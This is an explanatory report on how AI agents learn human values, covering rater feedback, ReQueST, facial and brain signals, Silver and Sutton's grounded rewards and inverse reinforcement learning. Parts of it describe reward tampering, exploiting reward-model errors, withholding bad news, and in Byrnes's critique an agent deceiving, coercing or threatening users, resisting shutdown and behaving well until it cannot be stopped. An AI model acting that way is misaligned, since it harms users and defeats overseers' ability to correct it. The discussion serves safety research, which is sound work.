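Comparing clips didn't suit this setting because two five-minute episodes might have different rooms, objects and requests, making it hard to say which went better. Instead, raters watched a single recording and marked the moments when the solver made progress towards what the setter had asked for, or went backwards. In one episode the setter asked for a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters marked picking up the right object as progress and would mark dropping it on the floor as a step back.

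Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The recordings showed people playing with each other, people playing with the agent, and sessions in which a second person took control of the agent's body when it was failing. A mark can carry more than the one bit for good or bad because the rater also chooses when to make it. If raters place marks to the nearest second, the choice of 14 seconds out of an episode's 300 can carry up to 78 bits, in addition to the 14 bits for good or bad.

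The team trained a network to give a utility U to everything that had happened in an episode up to a given moment. It used the Bradley-Terry formula again, with two moments of one episode in place of two clips:

P(later moment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[ U(earlier) − U(later) ])

Training pushed the utility of the later of two moments above that of the earlier one if all the marks between them were positive, and below it if they were all negative. The team left out pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. It also made artificial failures by attaching the wrong instruction to a recording or swapping in an answer from another conversation, so that the network would learn to check behaviour against the request.

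The agent should finish an episode with a higher utility than it started with. If x₀ is the situation at the start and x_T the situation at the end, the total gain can be split into steps:

U(x_T) − U(x₀) = [ U(x₁) − U(x₀) ] + [ U(x₂) − U(x₁) ] + … + [ U(x_T) − U(x_{T−1}) ]

Every utility except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The reward for a single step is therefore

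r = U(next) − U(now)

If the utility rises from 0 to 2 when the agent picks up the tissue roll and falls back to 0 when the agent drops it, the rewards are +2 and −2. An agent that got a fixed reward for every pick-up could keep earning reward by repeatedly picking up the roll and dropping it, but this agent would gain almost nothing by doing so.

During reinforcement learning, the agent also kept imitating people. Its instructions came from recordings of human setters, so it could not get an answer if it asked what they meant.

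In one scripted test, "Position", the agent had to put one object next to another. Training by imitation alone had stopped improving performance, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. In live sessions, people judged this agent successful 89% of the time, about 92% of the human success rate. It also finished tasks sooner than the agent trained by imitation alone. On a set of 162 difficult scenarios, it outperformed an imitation-only agent more than twice its size.

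The team trained another agent on rewards from the hand-written checks behind six scripted tests, such as lifting or counting objects. It did well on those tests but poorly with people, presumably because people ask for far more things in far more ways. An agent trained without human text and rewarded only for what a simulator can measure could likewise get excellent scores and still be of little use to the people it meets.

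Learning from approval can also help an agent outperform the people it copied. The team had the agent build towers on request in two rounds, collecting new judgements in each. After the second round, judges rated it above human players on that task. The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving objects.

The many marks give only narrow evidence about values, because raters looked for progress towards the current instruction and for conspicuous mistakes. If a solver had pushed past someone to fetch the tissue roll, the scheme did not ensure that anyone would object. The team also warns that its agents may be short-sighted, avoiding an action that raters usually mark as a step back even when it is the only way to reach the goal. The same bias could lead an agent that learned from people's immediate reactions to withhold bad news, because hearing it upsets them.

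### Asking about imagined behaviour

People can only judge what they see, so an agent normally has to do something wrong before anyone can tell it not to. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called ReQueST to avoid this. A network first learns to predict how the world responds to actions. The system uses this network to generate imagined episodes, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model is trained on these labels, and the agent acts for real only when the person is satisfied with that model.

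The system looks for four kinds of imagined episodes: those that several reward models disagree about, those predicted to be very good, those predicted to be very bad, and those unlike anything the person has seen. Episodes predicted to be very good matter because some will show bad behaviour that the reward model has overrated, and the person can correct the error before the agent exploits it.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate ReQueST with a runaway train. Suppose that in every case the agent has seen, either one of the tracks was empty or the train was already heading for the smaller group. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible and someone who refuses to steer a train at anybody would have given the same verdicts. They would disagree only if the train were heading for the larger of two groups. Such cases almost never happen, so an agent that waited to observe one would probably never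 learn the difference. With ReQueST, the agent could make one up and ask a person to judge it. This is the most promising way to learn from approval how people judge rare and imagined cases.

The experiments were much simpler, and the users were simulated. In one, an agent had to cross a square without entering a trap that was far from where it had trained. ReQueST identified all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that asked only about places they had visited didn't learn about the trap and failed 75% of the time.

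*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with real people and a 3D world, where the agent had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world so that a network could learn to simulate it. They then spent 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve, between −1 and 1, of how much reward each moment deserved.

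The agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Only the contractors fell during its training. The standard agent ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Sketches also worked far better than the labels Reddy and colleagues had used. With labels, the agent barely ate one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed it eating anything.

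Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to base the curve on the distance to the nearest apple and to make it negative near danger, so the contractors weren't exactly expressing approval. The best policy under those sketches would have been to stand beside an apple forever, so the researchers programmed a bonus for eating it. The experiment shows that people can pass a rule to an agent by sketching, but not how well sketches would convey wishes that nobody had written down.

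In another version of the world, the distance between two red blocks set the agent's reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward at the maximum, and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because people had already given low scores to imagined clips in which it got too close to the blocks. This works only when people can recognise tampering, and Rahtz and colleagues expect that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognise.

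Neither world had people in it. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) lists worlds with other agents as a next step. To ask a judge whether someone would mind an interruption, the agent would have to imagine that person well enough for the judge to tell, so it would already need to know a good deal about people.

### Reading approval from faces and brain signals

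People react, without being asked, to what an agent does, for example by scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner. An agent that could interpret these reactions could learn from everyday contact with people, without needing words.

But an agent can't know in advance what a facial expression means. A smile, for example, can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) solved this by paying people according to how well an agent did. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told the watchers only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Because the researchers knew what each event was worth to the watchers, they could train a network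 to predict its value from facial movements, nods and head shakes.

Facial reactions are a weak signal. Six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of event from the recordings alone, and only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance. In live sessions with ten new observers, the taxi learned from their faces as it drove. It scored better than a taxi driving at random in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking of the events that leads to the best driving.

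The network took only the observer's face as input, not the road, so Cui and colleagues could try it on a different task. It used observers' reactions to rate eight recordings of a robot sorting cans for recycling. Averaged across observers, its ranking agreed fairly well with the true one, at 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, all of these observers had also watched the taxi, and they were sitting in a quiet room with money at stake. People at home are usually focused on something else, so a frown may have nothing to do with the agent.

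Other researchers have tried using brain signals instead of facial expressions. When a person notices an error, their brain produces an error-related potential, a brief electrical signal that electrodes on the scalp can detect. The signal is involuntary, so the person doesn't have to do anything to produce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for reducing this signal to "error" or "no error", which discards any information about degree or confidence. Many of these systems also need adjusting for each user.

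In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder estimated the probability that an observer would see a robot's current action as a mistake, and the researchers added this to the robot's reward. The success rate was 22% without the brain signal, 37% with the most helpful weighting, and 14% with a heavier one. The spread around each rate was larger than the rate itself, so chance may explain much of the difference between them.

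A slower technique called fNIRS uses near-infrared light to track blood flow in the front of the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) found that these signals can be matched to how well an agent performs, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) tries to distinguish several levels of performance. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses the signals to adjust a robot's rewards, its estimates of value, and which recorded experiences it learns from most.

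Brain signals are unlikely to be a shortcut to learning human values. They may show that someone noticed a mistake, but they would not reveal a lie that the person believes.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

All these methods rely on people to judge behaviour, and people may judge it badly. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), object that raters usually approve or reject an action before anyone has seen its consequences. For example, an expert may reject a cake recipe that would have been delicious, so they argue that it is better to ask someone who ate the cake. An agent that depends on experts' predictions can't discover anything the experts fail to appreciate.

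They want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from events in the world. These include exam results, heart rate, profit and energy use, as well as people's reports of pleasure or pain. No single measurement captures what a person wants, so a neural network would combine them to suit the user's goal. In its simplest form, the reward might be

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where each g is a measured signal and each w is the weight it gets. For someone who wants to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would say from time to time how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the weights to raise that satisfaction. The agent learns how to improve the signals, while a slower process learns which signals are worth improving.

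Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to steer a large amount of independent learning. Arithmetic supports this, at least for simple goals. There are 161,700 ways to choose three signals out of a hundred, so 18 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick the right three. Finding good weights for them would take more answers, and real users give noisy ones.

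A text-free agent would have a harder time, because it would not know beforehand that heart rate is related to "fitness". The choice of signals is also a choice about values. No instrument measures whether an agent has kept a promise, for example. If no signal detects lying, no set of weights can penalise it, and the agent is corrected only when users find out and say they are unhappy.

Silver and Sutton think the arrangement could make agents safer. If an agent told to make paperclips began to worry people, its reward function could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents work alone for long periods, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

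### Could a capable agent game both levels?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he first criticizes the use of measured signals as rewards. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker can earn more by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for results on a Spanish exam can bribe the examiner. A sufficiently powerful agent might force its user to exercise without end and stop them from switching it off.

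User satisfaction is supposed to catch this, but the agent can also influence user satisfaction. An agent rewarded for positive feedback can get it by pleasing people, but also by deceiving or threatening them. Silver has suggested in a podcast that a system could respond to people's signs of distress. Byrnes answers that an agent could then benefit from changing people so that they show less distress.

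He thinks adjusting the weights on the signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous when a capable agent pursues it hard enough. He calls the space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Small versions of both problems have already appeared. The agent that pushed the red blocks apart interfered with its own reward, and the Pong agent exploited errors in a model of human judgement. In both cases researchers noticed the problem and had a remedy. Byrnes accepts that noticing and fixing such problems works today and will keep working for some time. He expects this approach to fail once an agent can foresee that people will correct it and plan to avoid correction, for example by behaving well until they can no longer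 stop it.

One reader of his post objected that an agent could not coerce people early in training without getting negative feedback, so it would learn that coercion is bad. Byrnes replied that a capable agent learns exceptions to its rules. For example, a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, and later learns when to sacrifice it.

Another reader suggested that gaming would hold back progress until somebody solved it, since nobody can use an AI that writes convincing papers with false results. Byrnes thinks developers could get round this without solving the underlying problem, by giving the agent its reward only after they had checked, perhaps months later, that the work was sound or the money was in the bank. The agent would then be useful and profitable until it became able to seize control of the reward.

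A third reader suggested that a supporter of Silver might argue that the plan is incomplete but researchers can improve it before AI becomes able to do irreparable harm. Byrnes answered that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution, though he guesses that it does.

None of the experiments with approval involved an agent that could manipulate its judges, so they can't settle the disagreement. Byrnes has the stronger case for very capable agents, because the replies to his argument depend on people noticing a problem while they can still fix it. For weaker agents, people's record of noticing and fixing problems favours Silver and Sutton.

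An agent that manipulates its judges to win approval has to predict their reactions, and might become better at predicting them than an honest agent. But it would be learning what wins approval, which can differ from what people would approve of if they knew everything the agent knew. Byrnes gives the example of AI systems rewarded for research on AI alignment. They would learn to write arguments that convince alignment researchers, and since those researchers have disagreed with one another for years, some of them must already be convinced by bad arguments.

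## Inferring what people value from how they act

Asking people for judgements takes their time, and a capable agent might learn to manipulate their answers. But people also reveal what they value through ordinary choices. A cook who gives a neighbour an onion, and makes less soup as a result, evidently cares somewhat about the neighbour's welfare. An agent that could work out how much would know something about how people weigh their own gain against others'. The written tests of language models didn't measure this, and the Playroom recordings contained almost nothing about it.

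Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines reward functions that nobody had to write by hand. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. For example, a policy for visiting a friend has to cover every junction on the way, while the reward function only has to assign a reward to being at the friend's house.

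A machine that is supposed to find out what someone wants has to infer that person's own reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a machine only has to copy an expert, it can use any reward function that leads to expert behaviour.

### One onion

Suppose two people are making soup for points in neighbouring kitchens, and one of them has an onion. If she keeps it, she earns 10 points and her neighbour earns none. If she shares it, she earns 6 points and her neighbour earns 10. Suppose she values her own points plus w times her neighbour's, where w is the number the agent has to infer. Keeping the onion is worth 10 to her and sharing it is worth 6 + 10w, so sharing is worth 10w − 4 more than keeping.

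If she always chose what she valued more, one choice would show only whether w was above or below 0.4. Researchers usually assume instead that people are noisily rational, and give the chance of sharing as

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp[ −b(10w − 4) ])

where b measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At b = 0 they might as well toss a coin, and when b is large they almost never choose the worse option. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to what people choose for themselves instead of which clip they prefer.

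Say that people in this position share 27% of the time. The formula gives that figure when b(10w − 4) is about −1, which means that

w = (4 − 1/b) / 10

If b is 1, w is 0.30, so people value a neighbour's point a little under a third as much as their own. If b is 0.5, people choose less reliably and w is 0.20. If b is −0.5, people tend to pick what they value less and w is 0.60, which means they would prefer to share but mostly don't.

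All three explanations fit the 27% perfectly, but they imply different actions for an agent acting on this person's behalf. The agent should keep the onion if w is 0.30 or 0.20, and share it if w is 0.60. The formula also treats every choice that goes against the person's preference as a mistake, so with w at 0.30, every shared onion counts as one. But 27% of people might share every time on principle while the rest never do, and the pooled percentage would be the same.

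### From one choice to a whole game

In a game, a player makes hundreds of small moves, and what matters is where they lead. The maximum-entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning extends the onion formula to whole paths through the game:

P(path) = exp R(path) / Z

R(path) is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of exp R(path) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If chance affects what happens, the formula must also include the probability of each outcome. Many policies would bring an agent to each kind of situation as often as people get there. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable behaviour, to add as few assumptions as possible to what people were observed doing.

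The algorithm finds the rewards by trial and correction:

1. Start with an arbitrary reward function.
2. Train an agent by reinforcement learning to score well on it.
3. Count how often the agent gets into each situation.
4. Raise the reward for situations that people got into more often than the agent, and lower it for situations that the agent got into more often than people.
5. Repeat until the two sets of counts match.

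The onion example shows why step 4 works. The slope of the log-likelihood, which tells the algorithm how to change w to make people's choices more probable, is

10b × (0.27 − P)

where P is the chance of sharing that the current w predicts. Take b = 1 and start at w = 0, with no concern for the neighbour. The formula then predicts sharing only 1.8% of the time, so w has to rise. If the algorithm moves w by a twentieth of the slope each time, w goes to 0.13, 0.23, 0.29 and 0.30, where predicted and actual sharing agree and the slope is almost zero.

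In a full game, step 2 takes the most computation, because the algorithm has to train an agent again each time the reward function changes. The agent also has to be able to practise in the world in question, which a text-free agent raised in a simulator could do easily.

### Sharing onions in two groups of Americans

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this algorithm to learn how generous people were in a kitchen game. They recruited 300 US residents online, 110 who identified as Latino and 190 as White, to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Each player had a kitchen with a stove and onions, and got 10 points for every soup, which took three onions. The player on the right had to walk much further between the onions and the stove than the player on the left. The player on the left could leave an onion for the other on a "cooperation bridge" between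 the kitchens, but this took time they could have spent making soup.

People played three one-minute rounds, on the left in the first and third and on the right in the second. The other player was always a bot, although nobody told them so. When the bot was on the right, it called for help with an exclamation mark each time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White players shared 0.14. The difference is statistically clear but small compared with the variation among individuals. It is less than half the standard deviation within either group (0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players), so knowing a player's group is very little help in predicting how much that player would share.

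According to the journal version's supplement, gender had twice as large an effect on sharing as ethnicity, with men sharing more than women. Nearly half of the Latino players were men, compared with 22% of the White players, so gender probably accounts for some of the difference in sharing between the groups. Oliveira and colleagues still found a significant difference after controlling for age, gender and politics. But they report no such adjustment to the agents' training data, so what the "Latino" agent learned probably also reflects its group's higher proportion of men.

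The researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short pieces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them, the onion went to the neighbour. A small neural network computed the reward from 18 numbers describing the scene, such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether the other player had an onion. The researchers trained one reward function on each group's recordings, one on only the pieces where the player shared the onion, and one on only those where the player kept it.

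The reward functions learned from both groups gave a high value to onions in the player's own pot, since getting them there was the point of the game. The function learned from Latino players gave a higher value than the one learned from White players to an onion on the bridge and to the other player holding an onion. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, an onion held by the other player was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players.

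This is the only experiment so far in this report in which an agent learned from people's behaviour alone how much they would give up for someone else. The agent read nothing and nobody spoke to it, so it meets the definition of a wordless agent. But it had a good deal of help from its designers, who chose the 18 numbers, one of which was whether the other player had an onion, because they were useful for describing the task. An agent that had to learn from the raw picture would first have to discover that the onion mattered.

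Players also had little at stake, because the researchers paid them the same amount however many soups they made. Sharing lost them game points but no money. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if players were paid for each soup.

In the second round, half the players met a bot that left onions for them. In the third round, these players shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. This is a problem for the method, because if w is a fixed fact about a person, a minute with a helpful bot shouldn't double it. Perhaps these players valued returning a favour, or had learned from the bot what the bridge was for. Oliveira and colleagues learned their reward functions from the first round only, and those functions contain nothing about favours.

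### Taking the inferred values somewhere new

The researchers point out that behavioural cloning would also have produced one agent that shares like the average Latino player and another that shares like the average White player, but they expected a reward function to be more useful when the situation changes. In the onion example, suppose the player loses 2 points by sharing instead of 4. A cloned policy that had learned only the frequency would still share 27% of the time. With w at 0.30 and b at 1, the formula predicts that people will share 73% of the time, because the smaller loss makes the onion worth giving away.

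Oliveira and colleagues tested their reward functions in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. They measured generosity as the average reward per step on a path that ends in sharing, divided by the average reward per step on a path that ends in cooking. This ratio was higher for the Latino-trained agent in every kitchen, and fairly high for both agents where sharing was quick. The ratio compares rewards, so it doesn't measure how many onions people would have shared in those kitchens.

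A harder test used money in place of onions. An agent received a salary at irregular intervals, paid unpredictable expenses, and decided at each step whether to give one unit to a poorer agent. On average it earned about 1.25 units per step and spent 1.2, so it could not afford many gifts. The poorer agent earned about 0.25 and had the same expenses. The Latino-trained agent gave more often than the White-trained one, and both gave more when they had plenty of money and the poorer agent had run out.

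The hardest step in this test was recognising that an onion in the other cook's hands and money in the other agent's account are both cases of someone having something they need. The researchers made that connection by hand. They built the earlier values, 0.27 and 0.08, into the agents' training on the new problem, so it isn't surprising that the agent with the larger value gave more.

Nobody has checked whether Latino and White Americans would differ in this way if they played the money game themselves. Oliveira and colleagues suggest doing so, and give a reason for doubt. In an experiment in East Africa, Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of gifts. The payoffs were the same, but the men saw the situation differently, which a single number for generosity cannot capture.

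Rajesh Rao, the senior author, expects the approach to improve with more data and more varied data, and says companies could use it to adapt a system to a culture before releasing it there (University of Washington, 2025). More data would help with the narrowness of the game, but it would not stop an agent from learning a group's vices. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could pick up prejudices common in the group it watches. They propose filters on what it learns and does, but whoever designs the filters must already know which of the group's habits to reject.

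### Several values and several people

Most choices involve more than one value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each value its own reward function and adds these up with weights, as Silver and Sutton proposed for measured signals. The weights make up what the paper calls a person's value system. The agent has to learn both the reward functions, which define what counts as safe or considerate in a given setting, and the weights, which represent how much a particular person cares about each value. It learns them from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

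They tested it on two simulated problems. In one, about firefighters, it was especially difficult to learn what each value meant in practice. In the other, about drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, the values were hard to separate because they were correlated. If the fastest road is also the cheapest, for example, an observer can't tell whether a driver who takes it cares about time or money until she has to choose between a faster road and a cheaper one.

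People first have to give the method a list of the values that matter in the setting. Without that list, an agent trained without human text that watched firefighters would have to discover for itself that rescuing people and avoiding danger are separate values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they know of no proposal that solves the whole problem, from finding the relevant values to combining those of people who disagree.

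Regard for other people is harder to infer when the others have aims that the observer doesn't know either. A cook who keeps putting onions on the bridge may care about her neighbour, or may simply like putting onions there. In the game that Oliveira and colleagues used, the neighbour always needed onions, so the two motives led to the same behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, showed how to tell them apart. For two people, their model is

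R = r(self) + λ r(other)

where r is what each person wants for themselves, and λ plays the same part as w in the onion example. At λ = 1 someone cares about the other person as much as about themselves, at 0 they don't care at all, and below 0 they would pay to do harm.

An observer can solve this by watching the same person with different partners. If the cook's next partner has no use for onions, she will stop leaving them on the bridge if she cares about her partner, but carry on if she just likes leaving them there. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if each person appears in two sufficiently different groups, an observer can work out λ exactly, and what each person wants up to a constant. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational, know what the others want, and care equally about everyone they meet. The last assumption is false, because people treat their friends better than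 strangers.

In simulated three-player games, the error in the inferred λ was 0.024 when the method had data on the players in several groups and 0.352 when it had data on only one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The researchers then simulated a kitchen with three mildly spiteful cooks, two of whom worked each shift. One wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver, and one wanted to do both. The method learned these preferences from recordings of the cooks. The researchers could then replace one cook with an AI partner and set its λ to any level, including levels of kindness that none of the cooks had shown.

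An AI partner based on a competing method, which had watched only one pair of cooks, did not help more as the researchers raised its λ, and in some cases the cook it worked with did worse. The AI was trying to help but was mistaken about what the cook wanted. This is a good argument that knowing what people want and caring about them are separate requirements, although all the cooks were simulated and behaved much as the method assumed.

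Driving is the most practical use of these ideas. A driver who slows down to let someone merge gives up a few seconds for a stranger, so the onion formula applies, with seconds in place of points. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work that infers what human drivers are trying to achieve and uses the result to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads. Success here is stronger evidence that inferred rewards can predict what people do than that they are what people want, since a car can merge safely without distinguishing a generous driver from a distracted one.

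### Any behaviour fits any reward function

In the onion example, people who share 27% of the time might value a neighbour's points at 0.20, 0.30 or 0.60 of their own, depending on how they turn their values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is completely general. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes:

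behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only an agent's behaviour, not its reward function or its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

If a cook hands over an onion whenever her neighbour asks, she may care about the neighbour and act sensibly. She may also want the neighbour to fail but always do the opposite of what would serve her aims, or she may want nothing at all and hand over onions automatically. More observation cannot show which explanation is true, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

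Scientists often face this kind of problem, because infinitely many theories fit any set of measurements, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether choosing the simplest explanation would work here. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. "She wants nothing and acts automatically" needs that program and a few extra lines, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation has to be longer because it must also specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they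 would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would include thousands of details like this. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the explanation that she wants nothing over the true one.

The claim that the true explanation is longer is an argument and not a proof, as they acknowledge. But they did prove that simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from the exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward function, and the second program is longer only by two minus signs. (The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could always invent one in which the right answer happens to be short.)

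Whatever an agent does to help a person, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case. This is because a set of values and its opposite can both fit the behaviour, and anything that serves one harms the other.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to knowing what people value than it may appear, because people's approval and objections are behaviour too. An agent that could predict everything people do could predict every thank-you and every complaint, whatever reward function it had inferred. But it would have no reason to treat a complaint as better evidence of what someone wants than the action itself. If a man eats a whole cake and then says he wishes he hadn't, the agent could predict both without knowing which one showed what he wanted. A language model has the same problem, since writing is also behaviour.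 Books contain far more remarks like the man's than an agent would hear in people's kitchens, but somebody still has to decide that such remarks are usually sincere.

### Which errors about people do harm

People who use inverse reinforcement learning assume one planner rather than considering every possible one, and their assumption is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function is misleading. They counted an inference as successful if it ranks all policies as the person would or, by a weaker standard, if it identifies the same best policies.

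| What the observer assumes | What the observer can safely get wrong |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | Nothing |
| People are noisily rational | How reliably they choose, as long as b is positive |
| People follow the maximum-entropy model | How much randomness they show |

The noisily rational assumption can also be somewhat wrong and still meet the weaker standard. It leads to the correct optimal policies whenever people take the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer it to the assumption that people never make mistakes.

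The second row is consistent with the onion example. Changing b from 1 to 0.5 changed w from 0.30 to 0.20, but under both values keeping the onion still ranks above sharing it in the original kitchen. If sharing meant giving up only 2 points, someone with w at 0.30 would prefer to share, and someone with w at 0.20 would have no preference. Skalse and Abate found more generally that none of the standard assumptions guarantees that an inferred reward function will still give the right ranking after the workings of the world change. A negative b causes errors even in the original kitchen.

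Under any of the three assumptions, an observer who is wrong about how much people discount the future will misjudge what they value. Suppose someone takes 10 points now instead of a prize three steps away. If her discount factor γ is 0.9, the prize must be worth less than 13.7 points to her. If γ is 0.8, it could be worth up to 19.5. An observer who overestimates her patience will conclude that she doesn't much want the prize. The observer must also know what else she could have done and what would have happened if she had. Someone who seems to ignore a neighbour's call for help may not know that the bridge is there.

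These results require the ranking or the best policies to be exactly right, but a slightly wrong γ might do only slight harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured how far apart the true and inferred reward functions could be. They found that very small errors in the assumptions about people can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. This needn't happen in every case. With one onion and one unknown, mistaking a b of 1 for 0.9 only changes w from 0.30 to 0.29. But there would be no warning in the bad cases. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, the calculation still gives a well-defined answer when its assumptions are false, and that answer may not be what the person wants.

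Missing information can mislead an agent as much as wrong assumptions about rationality. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees something at the bedside that never gets into the records, so a sensible treatment looks like a mistake. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the records that would make the doctor's choices look right. An agent that sees a woman wheel away a bicycle, but did not hear the owner lend it to her, has the same problem. It could infer that she has little respect for property or that it has missed something, and a small missing fact is often the better explanation.

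People also change while an agent watches them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assumed that the way people act stays fixed. A new player's choices in a game reflect what she hasn't yet learned as well as what she wants. Many of the cooks in the onion game were probably still learning, since each round lasted only one minute. People who know that a machine is learning from them may also act to teach it, which calls for a different kind of inference.

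### Extra assumptions, models of bias and varied situations

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. They must therefore be relying on shared assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose giving machines a small number of them. One might be that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which would rule out a negative b. Another might be that people usually mean it when they protest.

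Some useful assumptions are very modest. Even if an observer knows exactly how people turn values into choices, several reward functions can produce the same behaviour. For example, adding

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward changes no decisions, whatever numbers Φ assigns to situations, because the additions cancel along any path, as the Playhouse rewards for progress did, except for a fixed amount at the start. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result that removes the ambiguity by assuming that one known way of acting has an average reward of zero in every situation. If standing still is worth nothing, for instance, an observer can measure everything else against it.

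Researchers can also replace the assumption of random error with a model of the mistakes people actually make. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists several attempts. Some build in findings from psychology, such as people's dislike of risk, or their tendency to prefer a small reward today to a larger one tomorrow but choose the larger one when both are delayed by a year. One study compared many such models and found that wrong ones can lead to large errors, which shrink as the models improve. This suggests that an agent can make progress without a perfect theory of human irrationality.

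Other researchers try to learn the model of bias from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply to an agent that learned this model and the reward function together from the same recordings. The agent could avoid this problem by first watching people whose aims it already knew. Cui and colleagues did something similar when they paid the people watching their simulated taxi according to how well it drove. In a kitchen game that paid players for each soup, an agent could learn how often people make mistakes when they are trying to earn money. It would then have to assume that they make similar mistakes when they are trying to be fair. Skalse and Abate report that researchers who learned the model and the reward function in separate steps had considerable practical difficulties.

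The remaining approach is to watch people in varied situations, which a simulated world makes cheap. Each of the three explanations of the 27% makes a different prediction about the kitchen where sharing costs only 2 points:

| Reliability b | Weight on the neighbour w | Sharing when it costs 4 points | Sharing when it costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 27% | 50% |
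| −0.5 | 0.60 | 27% | 12% |

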